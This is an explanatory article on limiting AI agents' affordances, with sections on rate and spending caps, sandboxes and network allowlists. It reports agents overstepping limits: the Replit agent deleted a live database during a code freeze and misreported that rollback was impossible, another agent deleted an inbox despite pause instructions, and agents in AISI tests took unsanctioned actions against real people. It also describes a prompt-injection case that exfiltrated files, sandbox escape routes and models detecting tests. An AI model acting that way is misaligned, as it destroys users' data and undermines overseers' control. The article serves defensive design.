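# Limiting what an AI agent can do while it is being developed

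## What an affordance is, and why limits are tightest early on

Developers usually restrict what an AI agent can do while they are still testing it, so that any mistakes do little damage. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The restrictions apply to the agent's surroundings, such as the files and networks it can reach or the money it can spend.

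Replit, whose service builds apps from a user's description, restricts its coding agent in this way. Each app has a development database, where the agent and the user try things out, and a production database, which holds the published app's live data. The agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the production one, so if it deletes a table by mistake, the user loses test records. The agent's changes can still affect live data when the user publishes a new version, because Replit then applies structural changes from the development database to the production database. For example, a column that the agent removed in development is also removed from production. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval.

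Replit adopted this arrangement after an accident in July 2025, when its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur trying out the product. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a code freeze, when it had explicit instructions to change nothing without human approval. Replit was then using a single database for preview, testing and production, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent had said that a rollback would not work. Lemkin did get the data back, but he lost about 100 hours of work.

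An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that an agent has in a given setting. In July 2025, one of the Replit agent's affordances was a writable connection to the live database. A permission is a rule about how the agent may use an affordance, such as reading a database but not writing to it. A capability is what a model could do with suitable affordances. Replit later separated the live database from the test one, which changed the agent's affordances and permissions without needing to change its capability. The agent can still write a deletion command, but a mistaken deletion can now destroy at most test data instead of live records.

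The code freeze was also a rule, but it existed only as text in the agent's instructions, so nothing prevented a command that broke it from changing the data. A read-only copy rejects every write, whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

Much of this vocabulary comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) further divides capabilities into three kinds. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it might gain from its current situation. For example, a model that cannot add six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find an online calculator, so six-digit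 addition is one of its reachable capabilities.

Anyone who sets limits on an agent has to consider which capabilities it can reach. In April 2026, a coding agent working in the staging environment of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. A staging environment is a rehearsal copy of the live system, and on paper the agent's position looked much like that of Replit's agent today. But TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traces the loss to access tokens with broad permissions, which let the agent reach production from staging, and to backups stored on the same volume as the live data. Jer Crane of PocketOS blamed this set-up more than the model. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

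Other writers use the same words differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing agents, defines a capability as an action that a system can carry out with its tools. By that definition, Replit did remove a capability from its agent. In older work on operating systems, a capability is an unforgeable token that lets a program use an object. The definition matters when a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because readers need to know whether the model was unable to do the thing or only lacked the means to do it during the test.

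### Probability and severity

The risk from an agent depends on the probability that it does something harmful and the severity of that harm. Training a model to follow instructions mainly lowers the probability, as does oversight, in which people or other programs check the agent's actions. A quick overseer can also reduce the severity by stopping a failure partway, though nobody would have been quick enough to stop one that took nine seconds. Limits on affordances and permissions mainly lower the severity.

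The difference matters because the probability is hard to estimate. Let *p* be that probability for a single run of the agent, and let *S* be the worst-case harm, the largest loss the agent could cause under a given set of limits before someone or something stops it. The expected loss is then at most *p* × *S*. The developer of a new agent has little idea of *p*, but *p* cannot exceed 1, so the expected loss cannot exceed *S* however badly the agent behaves.

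Suppose that a test database would cost $500 to rebuild and the live one $5 million. A developer who gives the agent write access to the live database, and wants to keep the expected loss below $500, must show that the agent will destroy it in fewer than one run in ten thousand. If the agent can write only to the test copy, the developer doesn't have to show anything about its behaviour, only that it cannot reach anything else, a condition that did not hold at PocketOS. The $500 bound applies to each run, so a thousand runs could lose a thousand times as much.

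Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also of Apollo Research, use similar reasoning in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, though the harms they consider are much larger, up to and including human extinction. They point out that researchers have not agreed on which capabilities and tendencies could lead to a loss of control over an AI system, which component skills make up those capabilities, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. Nor does anyone know how to account for several capabilities working together. They therefore advise decision-makers to act on factors outside the model: its deployment context, affordances and permissions. For each affordance, they recommend asking whether the task needs it, thinking through every action it would make possible, and using permissions to block as many harmful actions as possible. For example, an agent that has to follow a social media site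 can be allowed to read posts but not publish them.

Stix and colleagues class the Replit deletion as a "deviation", too small and too easy to contain to count as loss of control. Their framework probably works better for accidents of that size than for the catastrophes they wrote it for, because a coding agent with a test database is easier to restrict than a far more advanced system. They acknowledge that such a system might persuade people to widen its access, or get round the restrictions in ways nobody foresees, and then *S* would no longer be a bound.

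The split between probability and severity is not perfectly clean, because taking away an affordance reduces the probability of some failures to zero. Still, the split is a good guide to what a safeguard needs in order to work. Training helps only to the extent that it has changed the agent's behaviour, which the developer has to check, while a limit on affordances works even if the developer doesn't know whether training has changed that behaviour.

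### Why development calls for the tightest limits

Stix and colleagues write mainly about systems in use, but Sharkey and colleagues also connect affordances to development. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it roughly corresponds to a difference in affordances. While a model trains on a fixed body of text, its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal, but its outputs affect almost nothing. Its contextual capabilities jump when a developer connects it to a command line. Training in a live environment already resembles deployment in the affordances it gives the model, and Sharkey and colleagues warn against giving a system in training root access to a supercomputing cluster or unconstrained internet access.

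The jump comes when the developer knows least about how the agent will behave. One demonstration can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but to prove that it has no tendency to do so, evaluators would have to observe it in a representative sample of all the settings it might encounter, which Sharkey and colleagues consider much harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

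Some tests also raise the danger on purpose. Evaluators measuring the most a model can do may switch off its ordinary safeguards, because a refusal would hide the ability they are looking for. Sharkey and colleagues borrow the biology term "gain-of-function" for experiments that draw out dangerous capabilities in a controlled setting, and they expect these experiments to become riskier as models improve. In 2026, agents under test at several organisations acted on real systems, so the concern is no longer hypothetical.

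Evidence about behaviour also goes out of date quickly during development, so test results for last week's version may be a poor guide to this week's. Sharkey and colleagues cite a method of further training that drastically improved a language model's performance using between 0.1% and 1% as much computation as its original training. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every request, can change what a system can do without any training.

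A severity bound stays valid for longer, because it depends on the agent's surroundings, which can remain the same from one version to the next. It does not stay valid indefinitely, because a more capable model can do more with the same affordance. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can interact with the world only by exchanging messages with researchers through a terminal. If the system is capable enough, it may persuade the researchers to give it internet access.

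Tight limits also have the fewest drawbacks during development, because no customers are waiting for the agent yet. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restricting a system makes it less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists worked out the main ideas in the 1970s, for computers shared by many people. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program will not pass the data on. Lampson treats confinement as a constraint the customer can impose when the program runs, rather than a property of the program, so the customer need not know how the program works.

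Lampson found that the constraint was hard to make complete. A program could leak data through an ordinary file or through the amount on the bill for its service. Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but he thought this quite impractical. He proposed a more workable rule, that any program a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Where blocking a leak was too burdensome, a customer willing to lose a little data could cap how much got out, which is in effect a limit on severity.

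In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They wrote that its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. For example, an airline reservation agent may need to make and cancel bookings but not to print a full passenger list. Because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered least privilege and seven other principles as a second-best, to help designers make flaws fewer and less serious.

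Developers of AI agents are in much the same position, but it is harder for them to decide which tools to grant. A booking program has a fixed job, so its designer can list what it requires. An agent with an open-ended task can find a use for almost any tool, so its developer has to judge which ones it needs, and a developer in a hurry will tend to grant too many.

The problem of safe exploration comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The system has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some may do damage that later learning cannot undo. Researchers commonly let the system practise in simulation or restrict it to actions where any mistake is tolerable.

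### Five kinds of limit and their common cost

Developers can limit an agent in five ways. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, restricts the files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. A rate limit caps the number of actions it can take in a given period, and a spending cap limits the money or computing it can use. Developers can also confine the agent to reversible actions, whose effects someone can fully undo within a stated time and at a stated cost. They can widen its permissions through staged grants, each of which takes effect only after the agent has passed a stated test under narrower permissions.

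Sandboxing has the broadest support among these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among the requirements for further progress in agent safety. Bengio and colleagues write that limiting how an agent can directly influence the world makes it much easier to oversee, but that a sandbox will not always suit applications in which the agent has to act on the world directly. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandbox is effective only if every relevant effect passes through it.

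All these limits can make tests less realistic, which is a serious drawback in development because a developer tests an agent to learn what it would do in real use. If an agent can write only to a practice database, the developer can't see how it treats a live one. Lampson cautioned that a program that works when free may not work when confined. Similarly, an agent may fail a task because the sandbox blocked a download, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the agent lacks the ability. The evaluator may also overrate an agent's behavior if the agent behaves well because something artificial in the sandbox reveals that it is being tested.

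In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) treat a sandbox as a bounded experiment on a stand-in for the deployed system. They propose that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it depends on. By that rule, a thousand clean runs on a practice database support a claim about live databases only as far as the practice database resembles them. Yet a developer may have only those runs to go on when deciding whether to give the agent access to live data, where the worst-case harm is far larger.

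## Estimating the worst case and capping rate and spending

To estimate an agent's worst-case harm, a developer can list every affordance the agent has, estimate the harm from the most damaging single use of each, and work out how many uses could occur before someone or something stops the agent. The estimate assumes that the agent does the most harmful thing available, as fast as it can, until it is stopped.

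### Listing the affordances

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of security risks in AI agents, lists common tools that can serve as a starting point. The list covers web browsing, running code, reading and writing files and databases, messaging other agents, and using outside services such as email, payments and cloud computing. The developer then adds anything else the agent could reach in its setting, including things nobody meant it to use. The access tokens that let the PocketOS agent get from staging to production would have belonged on this list.

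For each credential, the list should record what it allows, which may be far more than the task needs. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that usually paid Amazon Web Services (AWS) $10 to $15 a month. The agency had experimented with a chatbot that was meant to run on a cheap model and cost under $100, but its access keys gave full access to Amazon's AI service, with every model switched on. Attackers stole the keys and ran up a $14,000 bill in one day. A faulty agent with the same keys could have spent as much.

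For a customer-service agent that issues refunds, the start of the list might look like this, with invented prices:

| Affordance | Most damaging single use | Largest loss per use |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Refund the wrong person | $50 |
| Call the AI model | Send the longest request and get the longest reply | $1 |
| Email customers | Send a false promise to the whole mailing list | No clear ceiling |
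| Read customer records | Disclose every customer's details | No clear ceiling |

The $50 maximum holds only if the payment service rejects larger refunds. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the largest possible loss per refund is whatever the payment service will accept. Refunds and model calls each cost little, so the total depends on how many the agent makes, which the developer can limit. A single email or disclosure could be ruinous, so those actions need a different safeguard.

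### Limiting the rate

A common way to limit the number of actions is a token bucket, in which each token permits one action and is then removed. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens. A program outside the agent adds *r* tokens a minute and discards any that do not fit. When the bucket is empty, the program rejects further actions or makes the agent wait.

In any period of *t* minutes, the agent can use at most *b* tokens already in the bucket and at most *r* × *t* tokens that arrive during the period, so it can take at most *b* + *r* × *t* actions. The burst allowance *b* lets the agent handle a sudden rush of legitimate work, and the refill rate *r* sets the long-run average.

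A simpler limit counts actions in each clock hour, but an agent limited to 120 refunds an hour could then issue 120 just before ten o'clock and 120 more just after. A token bucket with *b* = 10 and *r* = 2 a minute allows the same long-run average but at most 14 refunds in any two minutes.

When an agent goes wrong, the harm continues through the detection delay, which is the time between a harmful action and someone or something noticing it. It then continues through the stopping time, which is how long people or programs take to halt the agent. Putting the sum of the two in place of *t* gives the largest number of harmful actions, and multiplying by the cost of each gives a bound on the loss:

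loss ≤ (*b* + *r* × (detection delay + stopping time)) × largest loss per action × number of agents with separate limits

Suppose the refund agent has *b* = 10 and *r* = 2 a minute, no refund can exceed $50, and the company needs 30 minutes to notice a fault and 5 minutes to stop the agent. The agent can issue at most 10 + 2 × 35 = 80 refunds in those 35 minutes, so the company can lose at most $4,000.

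Most of that loss comes from the detection delay. Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 15 would reduce the bound to $2,500, while cutting the burst allowance from 10 to 5 would reduce it only to $3,750. If the fault began on a Friday evening and nobody noticed for 60 hours, the agent could issue 7,220 refunds under the same rate limit, worth $361,000. A developer should therefore use the longest delay that could plausibly occur in this estimate, including nights and weekends, and should measure it in drills.

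The formula can also be used to set the limits from an acceptable loss. A company that can afford to lose only $1,000 can allow 20 refunds in those 35 minutes, for example with *b* = 6 and *r* = 0.4 a minute. That rate is 24 refunds an hour, and if genuine customers ask for more, some of them will have to wait. The company can then accept the queue, hire someone to watch the agent, or accept a larger possible loss.

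If the company runs twenty such agents, each with its own bucket, the bound rises to $80,000. All twenty could fail at once, because copies of one model with the same instructions can easily share a fault. A $5,000 cap on the group's combined refunds lowers the bound to that amount, however many agents fail, provided that the payment service keeps one running total for the group and only a person can reset it.

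### Knight Capital's missing limits

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes through an automated system that lacked such limits. The system was a conventional program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

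A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, which left long-disused code in place there. That code used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count and had not retested the rest of the code. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders to the market even after those customers' orders were filled. The system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

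That is about 1,500 trades a second, at an average loss of roughly $115 each. A limit on the size of a single trade would have made little difference, because the loss was so large due to the number of trades. It also mattered where a limit was applied. A counter on orders entering the system would have reached only 212, and the SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control just before orders left for the market. Similarly, an AI agent can issue one command that starts a loop of a thousand requests. The service that carries out the requests can count them all.

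The account in which Knight's unwanted trades accumulated had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

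Both waiting times in the formula were longer than they needed to be. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault, the first 89 minutes before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While attempting a repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to malfunction as well.

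The formula uses a fixed figure for the largest loss per action, but Knight's trades pushed prices up or down as they accumulated. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over ten percent. Where each action can make the next one more expensive, the developer has to estimate the loss from all the actions together, and a cap on the total position is safer than a cap on the number of trades.

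Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. A list of affordances avoids that mistake because it starts from what the system can do, which shows where controls are missing. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill, and had responded with fixes for that particular fault.

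### Capping the money

A spending cap limits the loss directly, so the developer does not have to estimate how many actions the agent will take or what they will cost. Several cases from 2026 show how much agents and automated AI jobs can spend without a cap.

InfoQ reports that in May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeated the set-up several times, duplicating everything. The owner found out a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. The hobbyists estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS later agreed to reduce the bill to $1,894.

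Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, ran up a bill of about $1,000 with an agent over one weekend, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes a project that used Anthropic's Claude to match author records with product listings. It ran 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. An Amazon financial auditing tool overran by about $541,000, and a delivery project by $134,000. Amazon called these isolated examples, and its engineers are now building automatic limits on project spending.

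Amazon's project had a budget, but that did not stop the spending. An overrun of 860% implies an original budget of just under $190,000. If the job spent money at an even pace, a hard cap at that figure would have stopped it in its third week. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber said it had used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. An instruction to the agent does not enforce a spending limit either. Improvado, a marketing-data company, ran an agent through overnight benchmark tests with only one safeguard against extra charges, a line in the system prompt forbidding it to use a certain paid key.

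An alert notifies someone that spending has passed a threshold, while a hard cap blocks further spending. With only an alert, the agent can keep spending until the overrun is detected and the agent is stopped, and on a cloud service detection can be slow. InfoQ explains that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours and that AWS's budget tool relies on that data, so even an automatic response to a budget breach can come after the money is spent. If an agent can spend at most *v* dollars an hour and the figures arrive *h* hours late, it can exceed its budget by up to *v* × *h* dollars. At the pace of the May incident, a 24-hour lag would allow about $6,500 of excess spending, whether the budget was $10 or $1,000.

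An alert on the action can arrive much sooner. AWS records the launch of a server within minutes, so an owner who had set an alert on launches could have stopped the agent long before the charge appeared. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whose analysis InfoQ quotes, recommends also blocking expensive types of server in advance, so that the agent can launch only small ones. This block works without billing data or anyone reading an alert. It lowers the most that a single action can cost, but the developer still has to limit how many small servers the agent can run.

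A hard cap also stops legitimate work and may interrupt a task halfway. In a live service that could mean turning customers away, but during development it usually means a failed test run, so hard caps are easier to justify there. An alert at perhaps half the limit gives people time to investigate before the cap is reached.

To enforce a hard cap exactly, a payment system has to reserve money before each action. It keeps a running total of what the agent has spent and what it has reserved. When the agent asks to act, the system calculates the most the action could cost, rejects the request if that would take the total over the cap, and otherwise reserves the amount. After the action, it records the actual cost and releases any reserved money that wasn't spent. The exact price of a call to an AI model isn't known in advance, but the maximum can be calculated. If a model costs $20 per million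 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) and the developer limits replies to 10,000 tokens, no reply can cost more than 20 cents.

Reservation also keeps agents that act at the same moment from spending the same money. If $50 remains and two agents each check the balance before either has paid, both may conclude they can spend it. A system that checks the balance and reserves the money in a single step will accept one agent's request and reject the other's.

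A developer usually needs several caps at once, because each leaves a gap. The $50 limit on each refund allows any number of refunds. A cap of $500 per session limits the loss when a customer talks the agent into one refund after another, but the count restarts with the next session. A cap of $1,500 a day would limit the loss from the fault that lasted all weekend, though a fault could still use one day's allowance just before midnight and another just after. A daily cap also does little against a slow fault. Amazon's failed project spent an average of about $12,000 a day, which might not have stood out at a company of that size, so a long project also needs a cap on its total cost. A cap on the whole fleet covers any number of agents, but one faulty agent can use up the allowance and leave the others unable to work.

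Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting limits in a similar way, from a sandbox around the agent's program to rate limits and budget caps. They point out that actions that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. In their view, the designer's task is to find the tightest limits that still let the agent do its job.

### Payment systems that enforce limits on agents

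Payment companies have begun to build such limits into the credentials that agents use. The worst case depends on who sets the limit and who checks it.

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token, which lets one named seller charge a customer's card without seeing the card number. The token has a maximum amount and an expiry time, and the agent can revoke it at any time. Stripe records both the maximum and the amount the seller has already taken, according to its *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*. But the agent sets the maximum to match the price of the purchase, so the limit protects the customer from a seller who overcharges but does little to stop an agent from buying the wrong thing or buying the same thing repeatedly.

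Stripe's wallet for agents requires the customer to review every spending request. The agent states the amount and the reason, and receives a one-time card or a token only if the customer approves. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says that the company plans to let customers set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without them. With individual approval, the agent can spend no more than the customer has approved, but the protection weakens if the customer stops reading the requests. Huang and Zhou call this "approval fatigue". Individual approval is also of little use for a test that runs overnight, when nobody is awake to give it.

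The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards, handles purchases that an agent makes while the customer is absent. The customer first signs a mandate, a digital document that sets the conditions for buying. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, these can include a range for each payment, a total budget, a list of permitted payees and rules on how often the agent may reuse the mandate. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a second mandate for the exact amount. The company that holds the customer's payment details checks both mandates before it releases a payment token, and the merchant's payment processor checks them again. If the agent misread its instructions and attempted a payment that broke the conditions these companies check, the payment would not go through.

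The total budget is harder to enforce than the limit on each payment, because someone has to keep track of earlier payments. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 in total. To prevent double spending, it forbids the agent to create overlapping mandates, but this works only if the agent follows the rule. If a faulty agent bought tickets from two sellers for $900 each, each payment would fall within the limit, and only a company that kept a running total would detect the breach. FARIGate, a small vendor's gateway for checking agents' payments, records the budget and the rules on reuse but does not yet enforce them. A developer who relies on a total budget should find out which company keeps the running total and test whether it rejects a payment that exceeds the budget.

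### Time, steps and parallel copies

A time limit ends a run after a set period, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. In the refund example, stopping the agent after 20 minutes would limit it to 50 refunds, or $2,500, even if every alarm failed. This protection is lost if another program automatically restarts the agent with a full bucket, so the developer also has to limit restarts.

A step limit ends the run after a fixed number of tool calls. It works well against an agent that keeps retrying something that cannot succeed, which is a common way to waste money. The number of steps is a poor measure of harm, because one step may read a file and another may run a program that sends ten thousand emails. Step limits and time limits can also stop an agent that was about to succeed, so a test that uses them may underestimate the agent's ability.

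The number of parallel copies needs its own limit, since the formula multiplies the loss by the number of agents with separate limits. An agent that can start helper agents, each with a fresh bucket and budget, can raise its own worst case without limit. To prevent this, every helper should draw on the bucket and budget of the agent that started it, and the number of helpers running at once should be capped. Even then, agents working together may be able to do things that none of them could do alone.

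There is little evidence on how often developers use such limits. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agent products. Eight described restricting the agent's tools or how it could use them, nine described controls on the data or tools it could access, and seven required people to confirm or revise its actions. Only three mentioned stopping an agent that took too long or exceeded its budget. One ended runs after too many iterations, and another treated a slow tool as if it had not responded.

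Probably more than three of the 35 developers use time limits. Each discussed the controls for only one risk that their team had tried to reduce, so the other 32 may use time limits without having mentioned them. But all 35 worked for one company and had experience managing risks in agents, so they may be more careful than most developers.

The interviews are more informative about why developers hold back. Twenty-two developers said safeguards added engineering costs, and twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Thirteen said agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and seventeen worried that the available controls were inconsistent, often because they relied on language models themselves. Rate limits and spending caps avoid this inconsistency because an ordinary program can enforce them by counting.

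### Losses with no ceiling

Limiting the number of actions does not help when a single action can cause a loss of any size. A stricter rate limit would not have saved the PocketOS database, because the first deletion would still have gone through under any limit that permits at least one action.

In a smaller example, Goldman (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried an agent for weeks in a test inbox before using it on her real one. It then deleted her entire real inbox, ignoring her instructions to pause and ask for confirmation first. Yue wrote that she "had to RUN" to the computer to stop it. The weeks of successful trials gave her some evidence of how the agent behaved in the test inbox, but they did not limit what it could delete from the real one.

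Developers can sometimes make such a loss countable by giving the agent a narrower tool. If the agent can delete only one message at a time, a bucket like the refund agent's would let it delete at most 80 messages before someone stopped it. A tool that returns one customer's record per request would likewise expose at most 80 people in the same 35 minutes, and the company could estimate the cost of informing and compensating them. The developer must also make sure the agent has no other route to the data, such as a command line that can read the whole database.

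Some secrets, such as passwords, fit in a single message, so no rate of disclosure above zero is safe. Once a stranger has read a password, the harm depends on what the stranger does with it. The developer therefore has to keep the password somewhere the agent cannot read it.

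## Isolating the agent's files, network and credentials in a sandbox

A developer can keep a password, or anything else, out of an agent's reach by running the agent's commands in a sandbox. The AI model usually runs elsewhere, often on its provider's servers. When the model generates a command, a program outside the sandbox passes it in and returns the output to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built its testing software this way, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025).

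The software that enforces the restrictions also has to be out of the agent's reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four open-source agents, and in all of them the code that restricted access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-processing code could interfere with the file restrictions. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a check inside the agent's own application can examine a command before it starts but cannot follow the other programs that the command then runs. NVIDIA's security testers recommend leaving enforcement to the operating system, whose restrictions apply to every program in the sandbox.

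### Four strengths of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs make requests to it, called system calls, whenever they open a file, use the network or start another program. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in what separates the agent's commands from the kernel of the host, the computer running the sandbox.

Of the types of sandbox, a process sandbox puts the least between the agent and the host computer. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host, and the operating system blocks their access to certain files or the network. They start almost immediately and can use the tools already on the computer, but someone has to work out which files those tools need. With bubblewrap, a process sandbox for Linux, the user has to assemble the set of visible files by hand, as Stanford points out in its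 description of jai, an alternative tool. The agent can still damage any files the rules let it change, which on a programmer's computer usually include the project it is working on.

A container gives the agent's programs their own files, list of running programs and network connection. It usually starts from a saved image, so every run begins in the same state. Preparing an image with the right tools takes some work, but containers then start quickly and use little memory. If an agent deletes everything in its container, the developer can start a new one. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run its tools in containers that by default have no network access and cannot change their own system files, according to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*.

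Containers and process sandboxes both share the host's kernel. Developers can make the kernel harder to attack by filtering system calls. Docker, a widely used container program, blocks 40 to 50 of about 340 system calls by default, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*. The other 300 or so still reach the host's kernel, and a flaw in how it handles any of them could let the agent escape.

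gVisor, which Google developed, adds a substitute kernel between the container and the host. An attack written for the host's kernel then runs into gVisor's code instead, as METR's *Isolation Levels* explains. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and this is part of the manual for its testing platform. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to an ordinary container but warns that it may protect the host less well than a virtual machine would.

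A virtual machine (VM) simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An agent can have administrator rights inside a VM and wreck the operating system there without affecting the host. VMs start more slowly and use more memory, though slimmed-down versions called microVMs reduce both problems. NVIDIA says the slowdown is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Some software also fails. On METR's platform, microVMs do not run older 32-bit programs by default, and in one type of microVM a web browser won't start unless the user turns off the browser's own sandbox.

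Neither gVisor nor the microVMs on METR's platform can give an agent a graphics processor, the kind of chip that much AI work requires. A test that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. If such a test also runs untrusted code, METR advises other protections, such as cutting off the internet, monitoring more closely or having people approve the agent's actions.

Stronger isolation makes it harder for an agent to break out, but it doesn't limit how the agent uses the folders, connections and credentials that the developer has deliberately provided. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, all in virtual machines with open internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. No agent broke out of its virtual machine. The actions were all carried out over the internet connection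 that AISI had provided for downloading tools.

### Choosing which files to expose

A developer can copy files into a sandbox or mount the originals, which makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox. If the agent ruins a copy, the originals are unharmed. Changes to a mounted folder affect the originals immediately, so a virtual machine protects them no better than a process sandbox would.

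The developer can limit what the agent does in a mounted folder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists three settings for Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The third prevents the agent from deleting files in an overzealous cleanup, but the agent can still ruin a file by overwriting its contents. Stanford's jai can instead use an overlay, a separate layer that stores the agent's changes and leaves the original files unchanged.

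A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. Anthropic therefore advises working out where a path really leads before checking whether the agent may use it.

Many programming tools read a settings file in the project folder and automatically run any commands in it, often without a sandbox. An agent that can edit such a file can cause commands to run on the host after the agent has finished. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from changing these files, including those inside the project folder, even if the user approves the change. It also recommends blocking changes to anything outside the project folder.

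Read-only access keeps an agent from damaging what it can read, but not from disclosing it. In one experiment, AISI gave an OpenClaw agent no outside connections except to AI models and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent used traces inside the sandbox to identify AISI by name, infer the full name of the person running it, map part of AISI's cloud computing system and reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. A sandbox reused across tasks accumulates more of these traces, along with code and credentials from earlier work, so NVIDIA advises deleting and recreating sandboxes regularly.

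### Refusing network access by default

An allowlist blocks every website that isn't on it, whereas a list of forbidden websites leaves the agent free to visit any site that the list's author didn't think of. METR's sandboxes have no internet access by default, and at the stricter of its two levels, whoever sets up the tests must list each permitted website by its exact name. An individual task cannot add to the list. If the set-up allows no internet access, METR's software refuses to run a task configured to use it. If the set-up has its own list, that list replaces the task's without an error message, and attempts to reach a site missing from it fail during the run.

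Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommended refusing connections by default in interim advice issued in August 2026. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice sets out four levels of network restriction, from letting the agent connect to anything to cutting off all outside connections and running even the model locally. For particularly risky work, the NCSC considers it safest to download the necessary tools and information first, then disconnect the sandbox completely.

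A sandbox's network rules do not cover tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search. An agent in a sandbox with no internet access may still be able to look things up if the developer has left the provider's search tool on. METR advises treating any such tool as network access.

Even a short allowlist can permit more than its author intended, because each website offers many functions. Claude Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic's own service, so that service was on its allowlist. An outside researcher reported that instructions hidden in a file could lead the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service. The proxy, a program that relays and checks the agent's connections, allowed the upload because it was going to an approved address. Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination grants the agent every function it can reach there.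 The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the sandbox's own session token, so the agent can no longer use somebody else's account.

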